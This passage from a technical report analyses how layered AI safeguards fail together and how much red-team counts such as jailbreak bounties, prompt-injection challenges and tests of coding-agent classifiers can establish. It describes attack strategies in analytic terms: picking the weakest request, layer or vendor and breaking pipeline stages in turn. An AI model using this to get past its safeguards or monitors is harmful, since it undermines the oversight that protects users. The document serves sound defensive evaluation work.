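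Strong layers are more sensitive to correlation. A φ of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate of two layers that each miss 10%, but raises it about 11-fold for two layers that each miss 1%.

A low φ can also mislead when the layers differ in strength. If one layer misses 1% of attacks and another misses 20%, φ can't exceed about 0.2. It reaches that value when every attack that gets past the stronger layer also gets past the weaker one. The weaker layer then adds no protection, even though a correlation of 0.2 looks mild.

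Positive correlation usually shrinks the benefit of a second layer without removing it, because the second layer still catches some of what the first misses. With φ at 0.5, two layers that each miss 10% together miss 5.5%, so the second layer stops almost half of what the first lets through.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. To make critical systems more reliable, they proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. The expected benefit depended on the versions failing independently.

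Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers then ran every version on the same million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed.

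Some of the programmers had made the same mistakes. For example, at least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. This error caused one version to fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and the first version failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson caution that they tested only one application. They conclude that a system built from multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that multiple versions are useless.

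Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already proved that programs can fail together even if their authors work entirely independently. All it takes is for some inputs to be harder than others. Let d(x) be the difficulty of input x, meaning the share of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on x. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability d(x)². Averaged over inputs,

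P(both fail) = E(d²) = (E d)² + Var(d).

The first term is the product of the average failure rates. The second is the variance in difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. If a tenth of inputs defeat half of all programs and the rest defeat none, the average program fails on 5% of inputs. Multiplying the average rates gives 0.25% as the share of inputs on which two programs both fail, but the actual share is 2.5%.

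Attacks vary in how hard they are to detect, and an attack that is hard for one layer to detect is likely to be hard for the next layer too. This variation therefore helps an attacker facing layered safeguards, although it works against an attacker who keeps retrying one request.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the proof to programs that teams develop by deliberately different methods. The covariance between how difficult an input is for one method and how difficult it is for the other replaces the variance. This covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Suppose that half of all attacks use fluent text and half use gibberish. One safeguard misses 20% of the fluent attacks and none of the gibberish, and another does the reverse. Each misses 10% overall,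 so multiplying their miss rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%, but no attack gets past both.

### Why more layers stop helping

Engineers who design redundant hardware often describe shared failures with a single number, the beta factor (β). Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, defines it as the probability that, if one component fails, the others have also failed from a common cause. He cites data with values from 0.07 to 0.4. If two backup pumps each fail 1% of the time and β is 0.1, common causes alone will make both fail 0.1% of the time, which is ten times the 0.01% expected if the pumps failed independently.

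Littlewood gives an example of a system that works as long as two of its three components work. If failures were independent, each component could fail up to 1.8% of the time and the system's failure probability would still be below 0.1%. With realistic common causes of failure, each could fail only about 0.5% of the time.

If β is constant, halving each component's failure rate also halves the rate of common-cause failures. Littlewood questions whether β is constant, because work that makes individual components more reliable may leave the common causes in place. In that case, β rises as the components improve.

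Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, derives a similar result for AI safeguards. Suppose that there is a probability γ that a common cause defeats every layer at once. It might be a gap in training data that all the layers share, or a kind of misuse that the policy behind them overlooks. When there is no common cause, the layers miss attacks independently, with miss rates ε_1 to ε_n. Then

P(all n layers miss) = γ + (1 − γ) × ε_1 × ε_2 × … × ε_n.

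Adding layers shrinks the product, but the joint miss rate given by the formula never falls below γ. Eslamimehr states the formula as an upper limit, since a common cause might not defeat every layer. This is the common-cause model from the previous section, with layers in place of attempts.

For example, if γ is 0.5% and each layer misses 10% of attacks when there is no common cause, then each layer misses 10.45% of attacks overall.

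| Layers | Multiplying the overall miss rates | Actual joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| 2 | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.11% | 0.60% |
| 4 | 0.012% | 0.51% |

A tester might not notice the difference with two layers, but with four, multiplying the layers' miss rates understates the joint miss rate by a factor of more than 40. A developer who needed a joint miss rate of 0.1% would have to reduce γ, for instance by adding a layer that the common cause doesn't affect. Adding more layers of the same kind or making each layer more accurate would not be enough.

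### Same request, same input or whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that testers can easily confuse:

- **Same request:** An attacker optimizes a separate prompt against each safeguard. The question is whether the safeguards fail on the same requests.
- **Same input:** Every safeguard sees the same prompt. The question is whether they miss the same prompts.
- **Whole stack:** The attacker works against the assembled system. The question is how often the attack succeeds.

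The two-layer identity gives a stack's joint miss rate only when both layers see the same input. Two safeguards tested separately could fail on the same requests, but to different prompts that the other safeguard would have blocked. Their failures would then be perfectly correlated by request, even though none of those prompts would get past both. Separate results also can't show whether an attacker facing the whole stack would find a prompt that gets past every layer.

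The researchers tested seven safeguards on 100 harmful requests, mainly with Vicuna 7B. The strongest was a guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts and responses. The others were a filter for improbable text, a check for unusual tokens, two probes that read the model's internal activations, a system prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that runs several scrambled copies of the prompt and uses the majority result. An automated search built prompts from stock sentences and optimized them separately against each safeguard. The researchers ran each search three times with different random seeds.

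Among the 15 pairs of safeguards without the guard model, the correlation between which requests broke each safeguard ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. These correlations are not strong evidence of shared weaknesses, because two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.620. No pair exceeded that figure by more than 0.026, which is well within the noise.

Most of the correlation came from differences in difficulty between requests, as in Eckhardt and Lee's proof. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded without a safeguard, the average correlation fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The drop was 48% with another kind of attack and 34% on Llama 2, a model that refuses more readily, so the share due to difficulty varies.

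These correlations provide little information about the safeguards themselves, because most of the safeguards hardly affected the attack. It succeeded on 74% of requests without a safeguard and on 72% to 75% with five of the six weaker ones. With those five, whether the attack succeeded on a request depended mostly on whether the search managed to break the model. Multiplying such success rates can make useless layers look effective. If six safeguards never blocked anything, the attack would succeed 74% of the time against each one and against all six together, but multiplying the six rates would give 16%.

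Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all seven safeguards on the same 800 prompts. Two blocked nothing and left every response unchanged, so their failures had a correlation of exactly 1 with each other and with those of the unprotected model. The guard model blocked 786 prompts. The researchers recommend always including the unprotected model in such comparisons to show which safeguards have any effect.

They then attacked assembled stacks directly:

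| System | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% |
| Best of the six weaker safeguards | 65% |
| Six weaker safeguards together | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven safeguards | 2% |

The six weaker safeguards did better together than the best of them alone, but none of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. The difference between the guard model and the full stack is too small to be meaningful.

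When tested separately, all six weaker safeguards failed on the same 47% of requests, ten percentage points below the 57% measured for the assembled stack. Counting shared failures in the same way for the four pairs gave figures 7 to 9 points too low. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between layers, but luck in the search could explain much of them. With a success rate of 74% and a correlation of 0.62, the two-layer identity implies that two runs against the unprotected model would both succeed on only about 67% of requests. Counting only those requests would make it appear that two safeguards had lowered the success rate by 7 points, even though none were present.

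The evidence that safeguards interact is better for false refusals, where no search is involved. The full stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts. Of these, only 60 had been refused by at least one safeguard tested alone, while the other 23 had passed every safeguard individually.

### Dependence on the attack

The guard model's 3% failure rate also turned out to depend on the attack. In a second set of tests, a language model rewrote each request in response to the target's replies, and the guard failed on 19% of requests. The rewriting attack tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts as the original search. It was also much weaker against the unprotected model, where it succeeded on 22% of requests. The guard therefore cut the success rate of the original search from 74% to 3%, but that of the rewriting attack only from 22% to 19%. (These figures come from separate searches,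 so the comparison is rough.)

The filter for improbable text varied even more, blocking every prompt that ended in an optimized string of gibberish and none of the prompts built from fluent sentences. A miss rate measured against one attack therefore can't be multiplied by a miss rate measured against another. A joint miss rate averaged over a fixed mixture of attacks is also a poor estimate of the risk from an adaptive attacker, who can choose whichever attack works best. Researchers have defeated a safeguard pipeline by breaking its stages one after another.

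Testers can measure these correlations only if the safeguards sometimes fail. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the full stack on Llama 2, none of their 300 attempts succeeded. They acknowledge that their method works best on weak safeguards and that measuring correlation between strong ones remains an open problem.

### Rules and language models as layers

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how often safeguards for AI agents fail on the same input. The test had no adaptive attacker. It used 1,119 proposed actions, such as shell commands, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other layers were four language models that read each action and decided whether to allow it. Yang calls these models judges, but "screening models" is clearer because they act as safeguards here.

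| Pair | Miss rate of each layer | Predicted by multiplication | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two screening models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and a screening model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

By the two-layer identity, φ is about 0.43 for the two screening models and about −0.02 for the rules and a screening model.

Yang converts the joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, all with the same typical miss rate, that would produce the measured joint miss rate. The typical miss rate, g, is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, and

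equivalent layers = ln P(all miss) / ln g.

The two screening models in the table count as about 1.3 layers, so the second adds about a third of what an independent layer would. The rules and the screening model count as about 2.1 layers. Across all the pairs Yang tested, two screening models counted as 1.2 to 1.6 layers, and the rules with one screening model counted as 1.8 to 2.1.

This measure can also make a useless layer look valuable when the layers' miss rates differ greatly. Suppose one layer misses 1% of attacks and another misses 50%, including everything the first misses. The weaker layer adds nothing, but the formula gives 1.7 equivalent layers. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible value for each stack alongside the measured one. For the two pairs in the table, the lowest possible values are 1.00 and 1.06, so the contrast between them is real.

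Using screening models from different companies made little difference. Yang paired a DeepSeek model with models from other companies and found that these pairs were worth 1.3 to 1.4 layers, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for pairs from a single company. Eslamimehr recommends using different vendors to reduce common causes of failure, but these results suggest that changing the type of safeguard helps more. That conclusion rests mainly on one set of rules.

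Yang couldn't determine why the screening models failed together. Differences in difficulty between actions explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint failures, depending on the method. The measure of difficulty was imprecise, so the rest isn't necessarily due to a shared flaw in the models.

The results for the rules don't establish independence either. With only 7 joint misses in 560 actions, the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%, roughly a third to almost twice the predicted rate. The pairs did not pass Yang's formal test for independence, and Yang concludes only that the study detected no correlation.

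The rules also had an advantage on most of the actions because their developers had already used those actions to tune or patch them. On 87 dangerous actions from areas the rules did not target, mainly cloud services and other infrastructure, the rules missed 52.9%. Even if such a layer fails independently, it lets through about half of what its partner misses. Yang also tested the layers on another research team's collection of risky commands, and every layer missed most of them. On that collection, the rule pairs were slightly closer to complete overlap than to independence. An attacker who knew the rules could do more damage by writing actions that match none of them, which would leave only the screening model to catch those actions.

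The results also depend on what counts as a miss. One screening model referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as misses. The lower figure assumes that a person reviews every referral and decides correctly. The reviewer is another layer, with an unknown miss rate and possibly the same blind spots as the model.

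### Choosing which layer to add

A layer's miss rate poorly predicts how much it will add to a stack. Yang built four stacks, each leaving out one of the four screening models, and counted the dangerous actions that a new layer caught after all three models in the stack had missed them. In the results below, a referral to a human counts as a miss.

| Layer added | Miss rate alone | Extra catches, summed over the four stacks |
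|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with additions for cloud services | 11.1% | 86 |
| The remaining screening model | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| A blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The same action can count toward more than one stack, so these totals are useful only for comparing layers. The existing rules caught almost four times as many extra actions as a fourth screening model, although the two had similar miss rates. The additions for cloud services lowered the rules' miss rate by a fifth but caught no extra actions in the stacks, because the screening models had already caught those actions. The blocklist missed most dangerous actions but stopped a few that three language models had missed.

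A developer can measure a candidate layer's value by running it on attacks that the existing layers miss. This is only a first check, because adaptive attackers will look for prompts that get past the new layer as well as the old ones. Testers therefore need to attack the whole system again after the developer adds the layer.

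## What red-team counts can and cannot establish

Alotaibi and Ahmed made 300 attempts against the full stack of safeguards on Llama 2, and all of them failed. If each attempt independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, all 300 would still fail about 74% of the time, so a measured success rate of zero doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. The test can still put an upper limit on the true rate. That limit is lower when the test contains more independent attempts, and it applies only to attacks like the ones the testers used.

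### The limit after no successes

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would make this outcome only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 300 failures, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%.

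If the true rate is above the limit, a test of this size will find at least one success at least 95% of the time. Concluding that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below the limit would also require an assumption about how likely each possible rate was before the test.

The 3/n limit on the average success rate is valid for independent attempts even if their success rates differ. As shown earlier, these differences only make a run of failures less likely. Dependence between attempts makes the limit wrong.

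The limit is less reassuring for repeated attempts because the risk compounds. At a success rate of 3/n, another n attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A tester would need about 5,840 independent failures to show with 95% confidence that a campaign of 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of success.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant running Claude Opus 4.6. Its instructions prohibited revealing the secret or obeying commands in emails. In three days the assistant received 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders, and none of them got the secret. *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) reports that the total later reached 6,000 attempts, still without a success.

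The rule of three gives a limit of 0.05% per email, but the emails weren't independent. For example, one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If each person's emails all succeeded or all failed, the calculation should count the 2,000 people instead of the emails, and the limit would be 0.15%.

The assistant also carried information from one email to the next. After a few hundred attacks, it began skipping emails because they looked like prompt injections, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Later attackers therefore faced a more suspicious assistant than someone sending one malicious email to an ordinary inbox would. If only the first 500 emails are relevant to a single-email attacker, the limit rises to 0.6%.

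Most of the attacks were single emails, so the challenge provided little evidence about attackers who carry on a longer exchange. Irarrázaval considers a patient attacker with 20 back-and-forth emails more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. Willison likewise warns that 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated approach would fail.

### Ten runs of each scenario

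Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In its auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned from the security firm Trajectory Labs. The firm prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which Anthropic did not see in advance, and ran each ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 runs succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

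Ten runs of the same attack don't provide as much information about attacks in general as ten different attacks. Let m be the number of runs per scenario and ρ the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The variance of the total count is then larger than it would be with independent runs by the factor

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

This is the bracket from the common-cause model, applied within each scenario. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives an effective sample size, which replaces n in the formula for the limit.

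| Assumption about runs of one scenario | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 720 | 0.4% |
| Partly correlated (ρ = 0.5) | 131 | 2.3% |
| Always the same result (ρ = 1) | 72 | 4.1% |

The middle row is approximate because the design effect describes the variance rather than the chance of seeing no successes. If scenarios' success rates followed a Beta distribution with the same correlation, the limit would be 1.4%, so 2.3% is cautious. We can't tell from the test which row is right, because when every run fails there is no variation from which to estimate ρ.

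The 0.4% limit holds with 95% confidence for the average success rate over these particular 72 scenarios, if each has its own fixed rate and the runs are otherwise independent. The higher limits apply to the average over all the scenarios that Trajectory Labs might have written in the same way. For someone who needs one particular scenario to work, the only evidence is that scenario's ten runs, and ten failures give an upper limit of 26%.

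*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction for ordinary benchmarks. As the trade outlet Executive Gov summarizes it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. A safety claim about deployment usually needs the second kind of figure, and running 720 scenarios once each would have been more informative for estimating it than running 72 scenarios ten times each.

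The zero is also weak evidence that auto mode helped. Without auto mode or other extra safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 runs. If auto mode had no effect and the runs were independent, there would still be about a 14% chance of no successes in 2,160 runs at that rate. Better evidence comes from a different experiment, in which auto mode blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands and human reviewers blocked 13.6%.

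The attackers had optimized the injections against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the tested models. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that a targeted attack on Opus 5 in auto mode later succeeded in 60% to 80% of runs, with three variants tried five times each. This doesn't contradict the limits in the table, because they apply to the average over attacks produced the same way as the tested ones, and this attack was designed specifically for auto mode.

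### Models with terms for request, method and attacker

Attempts in a red-team test usually share more than a scenario. Two attempts may use the same method on different requests, or come from the same person attacking different models. A mixed-effects model, also known as a hierarchical model, gives each of these sources of variation its own term:

log(p / (1 − p)) = μ + request + method + attacker + model.

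The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. It can take any value, so adding the terms never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. The constant μ sets the typical success rate. An easy request or a strong method adds to μ, and a robust model subtracts from it.

If a tester is comparing a few specific AI models, each can have its own fixed value. Requests, methods and attackers are usually samples from larger groups, so their terms are "random effects". The statistical model treats the request terms as draws from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimates the standard deviation from the data. It does the same for methods and attackers, with a separate standard deviation for each. This pulls the estimate for a request with few attempts toward the overall average. After ten failed attempts on one request, its estimated success rate would still be above zero if attempts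 on similar requests had sometimes succeeded.

The terms can combine to make some attacks far more effective than a typical one. Suppose the typical success rate is 0.1%, and the standard deviations are 1.5 for requests and 1 for methods. A request two standard deviations easier than average has about 20 times the usual odds of success, and a method two standard deviations stronger than average multiplies the odds by another 7.4. Together they raise the success rate to about 13%.

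To predict a new case, the analyst keeps the terms that are known and draws the unknown ones from their fitted distributions. For a campaign, whatever stays the same throughout gets a single draw, and whatever changes gets a new draw for each attempt. The analyst compounds the resulting success rates and averages over many simulated campaigns. With the values above, 100 attempts give:

| What stays the same during the campaign | Chance of at least one success |
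|---|---|
| Request and method | 21% |
| Request only | 25% |
| Neither | 38% |

The average success rate for a single attempt is about 0.47% in all three rows. It is almost five times the typical rate because a few easy combinations raise the average. The beta-binomial model from the earlier forecasts accounts only for variation between requests, so it can't distinguish the first two rows.

Mixed-effects models are standard in fields where observations come in groups. Mobility Engineering's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* describes their use in defense testing, where a system may perform differently from one day to the next. A random effect for the day lets analysts generalize beyond the few days they tested on. Keller and colleagues compare simple averages with mixed-effects models on real and simulated AI benchmarks. The mixed-effects models also estimate how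 difficult each question is and how much of the variation comes from each source. A red-team report could use the same breakdown to show whether an attacker would gain more from changing the request or the method.

Such a model needs variety in the data. With one attacker, it can't estimate how much attackers differ, and with five methods, it can estimate the spread between methods only roughly. If every attempt fails, it can't estimate any of the spreads, and its predictions depend on what the analyst assumes about them. Bayesian versions state those assumptions explicitly as prior distributions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a toolkit for small evaluations, uses conventional confidence intervals but describes Bayesian methods as more principled for small samples.

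A prediction for a new method also assumes that the method resembles those already tested. If the testers used only public jailbreaks, the fitted distribution describes other public jailbreaks and could badly understate the success rate of methods a skilled attacker might invent.

### A thousand hours without a universal jailbreak

Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic offered rewards for jailbreaks of its cybersecurity safeguards. The public competition used Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5 itself. According to Anthropic's June system card, participants made about 100,000 attempts, which the company equates to roughly 1,000 hours of work. They found two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task, but no universal jailbreak. In a private competition on Fable 5, none of the 2,000 submissions succeeded.

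For the private competition, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.15% per submission. The public competition had two successes, a rate of 0.002% per attempt. After two successes, the 95% upper limit is about 6.3/n instead of 3/n, or 0.006%.

A universal jailbreak may take days to develop, so a limit per hour of work is easier to interpret than a limit per attempt. If discoveries arrive at a constant rate, 1,000 hours without one imply a rate below about three per 1,000 hours, or an average of at least 330 hours per discovery. Eight people working full time would put in 330 hours in a little over a week. The result is therefore compatible with Anthropic's expectation that the safeguards would hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts.

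Hours aren't interchangeable either. A thousand people who each try for an hour may all stop at the same early obstacle, while one expert with a thousand hours can get past it and continue. The UK AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards separately and, within a few hours, found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive cyber work. After about two more days, its testers sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but couldn't reliably get it to complete long tasks. The institute cautioned that these interim results don't measure how robust the safeguards are compared with others.

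The bounty's conditions also made success harder. Participants had no programmatic access for running large automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short cyber tasks. Anthropic doesn't consider this a significant weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

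Soon after Fable 5's release, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and claimed to have bypassed the model's restrictions. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports Anthropic's reply that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also argued that bypassing a model's refusals doesn't disable the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses.

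If the screenshots are genuine, they would count as a success under a definition that treats any answer after a refusal as a jailbreak, but might not under one that requires meaningful help with a serious attack. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity. An upper limit on the success rate calculated from zero successes is therefore useful only when accompanied by the definition of success used in the count.

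### How judging errors accumulate

Even with an agreed definition of success, a judge can apply it wrongly, and the chance of at least one false success grows with the number of attempts, just as it does for real successes. If a judge marks 0.1% of harmless responses as successes, independently each time, and one marked success is enough to count as a failure of the safeguard, a perfect safeguard will appear to fail on about 63% of requests after 1,000 attempts at each.

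The Llama 2 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the measured success rate depends on the judge when each request gets many attempts. They collected 100 responses to each of 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Keyword matching counts a response as a success if it contains no stock refusal phrase, and by that measure 100% of the requests had at least one success. The figure was 80% with a trained classifier, 50% with a stricter language-model judge, and about 42% in an informal manual check. Some responses without a refusal phrase were incoherent text containing words from the request.

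A very low error rate could explain the remaining gap between the stricter judge and the manual check. If 42% of requests truly succeeded, false successes on about 14% of the others would bring the total to 50%. An error rate of only 0.15% per response would produce that many false successes over 100 responses to each request. But the manual check was subjective, so it isn't a firm standard either.

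The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between attacks. Across three models, attacks that translated requests into less common languages succeeded 96% of the time according to keyword matching but 2.7% according to the stricter judge. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for scoring only translated the request back into English. But stricter judges don't always find fewer successes. The trained classifier found none for an attack based on fictional scenarios, whereas the language-model judge found 37%. Without independent labels for the individual responses, Nguyen and colleagues couldn't determine which judge was wrong.

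Testers can remove most false successes by having a person check every response the judge flags, since few responses are usually flagged. Proving in advance that the judge is accurate enough takes far more work. By the rule of three, the judge must classify about 3,000 harmless responses without an error to show that its false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Showing that the chance of any false success in 1,000 attempts is below 5% would require about 58,000.

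Requiring several judges to agree, as Franco does with four of five, can help if their mistakes differ. If each judge independently misjudged 1% of harmless responses, at least four of the five would be wrong about the same response only about once in 20 million harmless responses. Judges that share a blind spot would be wrong together much more often, just as screening models tend to miss the same dangerous actions.

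Missed successes have the opposite effect and are harder to find, because nobody reviews responses that the judge passed as harmless. If the judge detects a share s of real successes, recording none in n attempts limits only the rate of detected successes, and the limit on the true rate becomes 3/(n × s). A judge that misses half of all successes therefore doubles the limit. Missed successes are less of a problem when success is easy to verify, such as when the attacker is trying to extract a particular secret.

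### Estimating weaknesses that nobody has found

When a test does find some weaknesses, the pattern of repeats contains information about those it missed. If testers keep finding the same few, they have probably found most of what their methods can reach. If nearly every success reveals something new, there are probably many more to find. Good–Turing estimation, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, makes this precise:

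chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / number of attempts.

To see why, let p_i be the probability that an attempt reveals weakness i. The chance of seeing that weakness exactly once in n attempts is n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n − 1). Summing over all weaknesses gives the expected number seen exactly once. Dividing by n leaves the sum of p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n − 1), which is the chance that the last attempt revealed a weakness all earlier attempts had missed. The chance that the next attempt will reveal a new weakness is slightly lower, so the estimate is a little too high on average.

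If 1,000 attempts reveal 12 kinds of weakness, five of them only once, the estimated chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is 0.5%. The two task-specific jailbreaks in Anthropic's public bounty would give an estimate of one new kind per 50,000 attempts if they relied on different weaknesses, but two discoveries are too few for that estimate to be very precise.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species a survey has missed. A fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find faults. Böhme treats each path through the software as a species and each input as a captured animal. The estimate works even if the fuzzer has found no vulnerabilities, because some paths will still have been taken only once. An input that exposed a vulnerability would also reveal a new species, so the chance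 that the next input exposes a vulnerability is no higher than the chance that it reveals a new species.

If testers apply the formula only to successful attacks, it gives zero when there are none, however few attempts they made. The rule of three works better in that case. Testers could follow Böhme and sort failed responses into kinds too, but these have no obvious counterpart to a program path, so the estimate would depend on how finely the testers divided the responses.

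The estimate also depends on who makes the attempts. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that a fuzzer's results describe what the fuzzer is likely to find, whereas reports from beta testers can describe what users are likely to encounter. Similarly, attempts by bounty participants can help estimate the chance that another participant will find something new, but they don't show how often ordinary users will trigger a weakness or how widely an attacker could exploit one after finding it.

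Their "upper bound" holds on average, not with 95% confidence. In one of their simulations, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time.

Adaptive search causes larger errors because Good–Turing estimation assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. Fuzzers build on inputs that reached unusual parts of a program, which can make new discoveries more likely than past results suggest. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing with an adaptive tool and found them reasonably accurate, with a bias that shrank as the number of inputs grew. This is encouraging for fuzzers, which run enormous numbers of inputs, but less so for a red team that makes a few thousand attempts and changes its approach along the way.

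Human attackers also copy what works. If 1,000 attempts reveal ten weaknesses, each seen once, the estimate is 1%. If the participants then reuse each successful method five times, the total rises to 1,050 attempts and no weakness has appeared only once. The estimate drops to zero, even though nobody has searched for anything new. A bounty that pays only for new methods creates the opposite bias, because it discourages repeats and leaves most weaknesses with a single report.

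Testers can count each weakness at most once per campaign and divide by the number of campaigns. This removes repeats within a campaign but not copying between participants, so testers also need to record where each attacker got the method.

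## Estimating cumulative risk for a deployed system

A red team measures how often its own attacks succeed. To estimate the risk from a deployed system over a year, a developer also needs to know how many people will attack it, what they want, how long they will keep trying, what stops them and how much harm a success causes. If attackers run N campaigns a year, a share s of them succeed, and each success causes damage D, then

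expected harm per year = N × s × D.

This holds even if campaigns depend on one another, as long as s is the correct average and damage is proportional to the number of successes. But the chance of at least one success in the year depends on how campaigns are related and on how the developer treats uncertainty about N. Suppose that each attacker runs one campaign with an independent 2% chance of success, and that experts think 1 attacker and 99 attackers are equally likely. Compounding over the average of 50 attackers gives a 64% chance of at least one success. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each number of attackers, 2% and 86%, and then average the two, which gives 44%.

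### One request or the easiest one

An attacker who wants one particular answer has to overcome the safeguards on that request, while one who would accept any harmful answer can use the easiest request they find. In the computer-use test of Claude Opus 5 described earlier, every success came from the same one of the 14 scenarios. With 200 attempts, an attacker who needed a randomly chosen scenario had about a 7% chance of success, while one who knew which scenario was weak was almost certain to succeed.

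In the Beta example with a 1% average success rate, 100 attempts at one randomly chosen request had a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. If an attacker can tell in advance which of ten requests is easiest and uses all 100 attempts on it, the chance rises to about 87%.

Attackers can often tell which subjects are easier to jailbreak, because the differences are large. Davies reports that jailbreaking a model took about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Attackers can also choose between companies. In the FAR.AI tests, Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated with 95% confidence that finding one there, if one exists, would cost more than $14,200.

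That limit applies only to the average cost. If the average were exactly $14,200, about one attacker in ten would succeed for less than $1,500. The estimates also depend on how efficiently the attacker searches. For chemical weapons requests on Grok 4.5, the cost was $102 for an attacker who first tried each candidate on eight requests, and $719 for one who tested every candidate in full.

### The effect of bans

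Many campaigns end because the company bans the account. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that each failure leads to a ban with probability b. Let s be the chance that the account succeeds before a ban. Either the first attempt succeeds, or it fails without a ban and the attacker is back at the start:

s = p + (1 − p)(1 − b)s, so s = p / [p + b(1 − p)].

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a 1% chance of leading to a ban, an attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens has a 9.1% chance of success. Without bans, an attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed. When both rates are small, the odds of eventual success are roughly the success rate per attempt divided by the ban rate, so halving the success rate helps about as much as doubling the ban rate.

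| Chance of a ban after each failure | One account succeeds | At least one of ten accounts succeeds, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 61% |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

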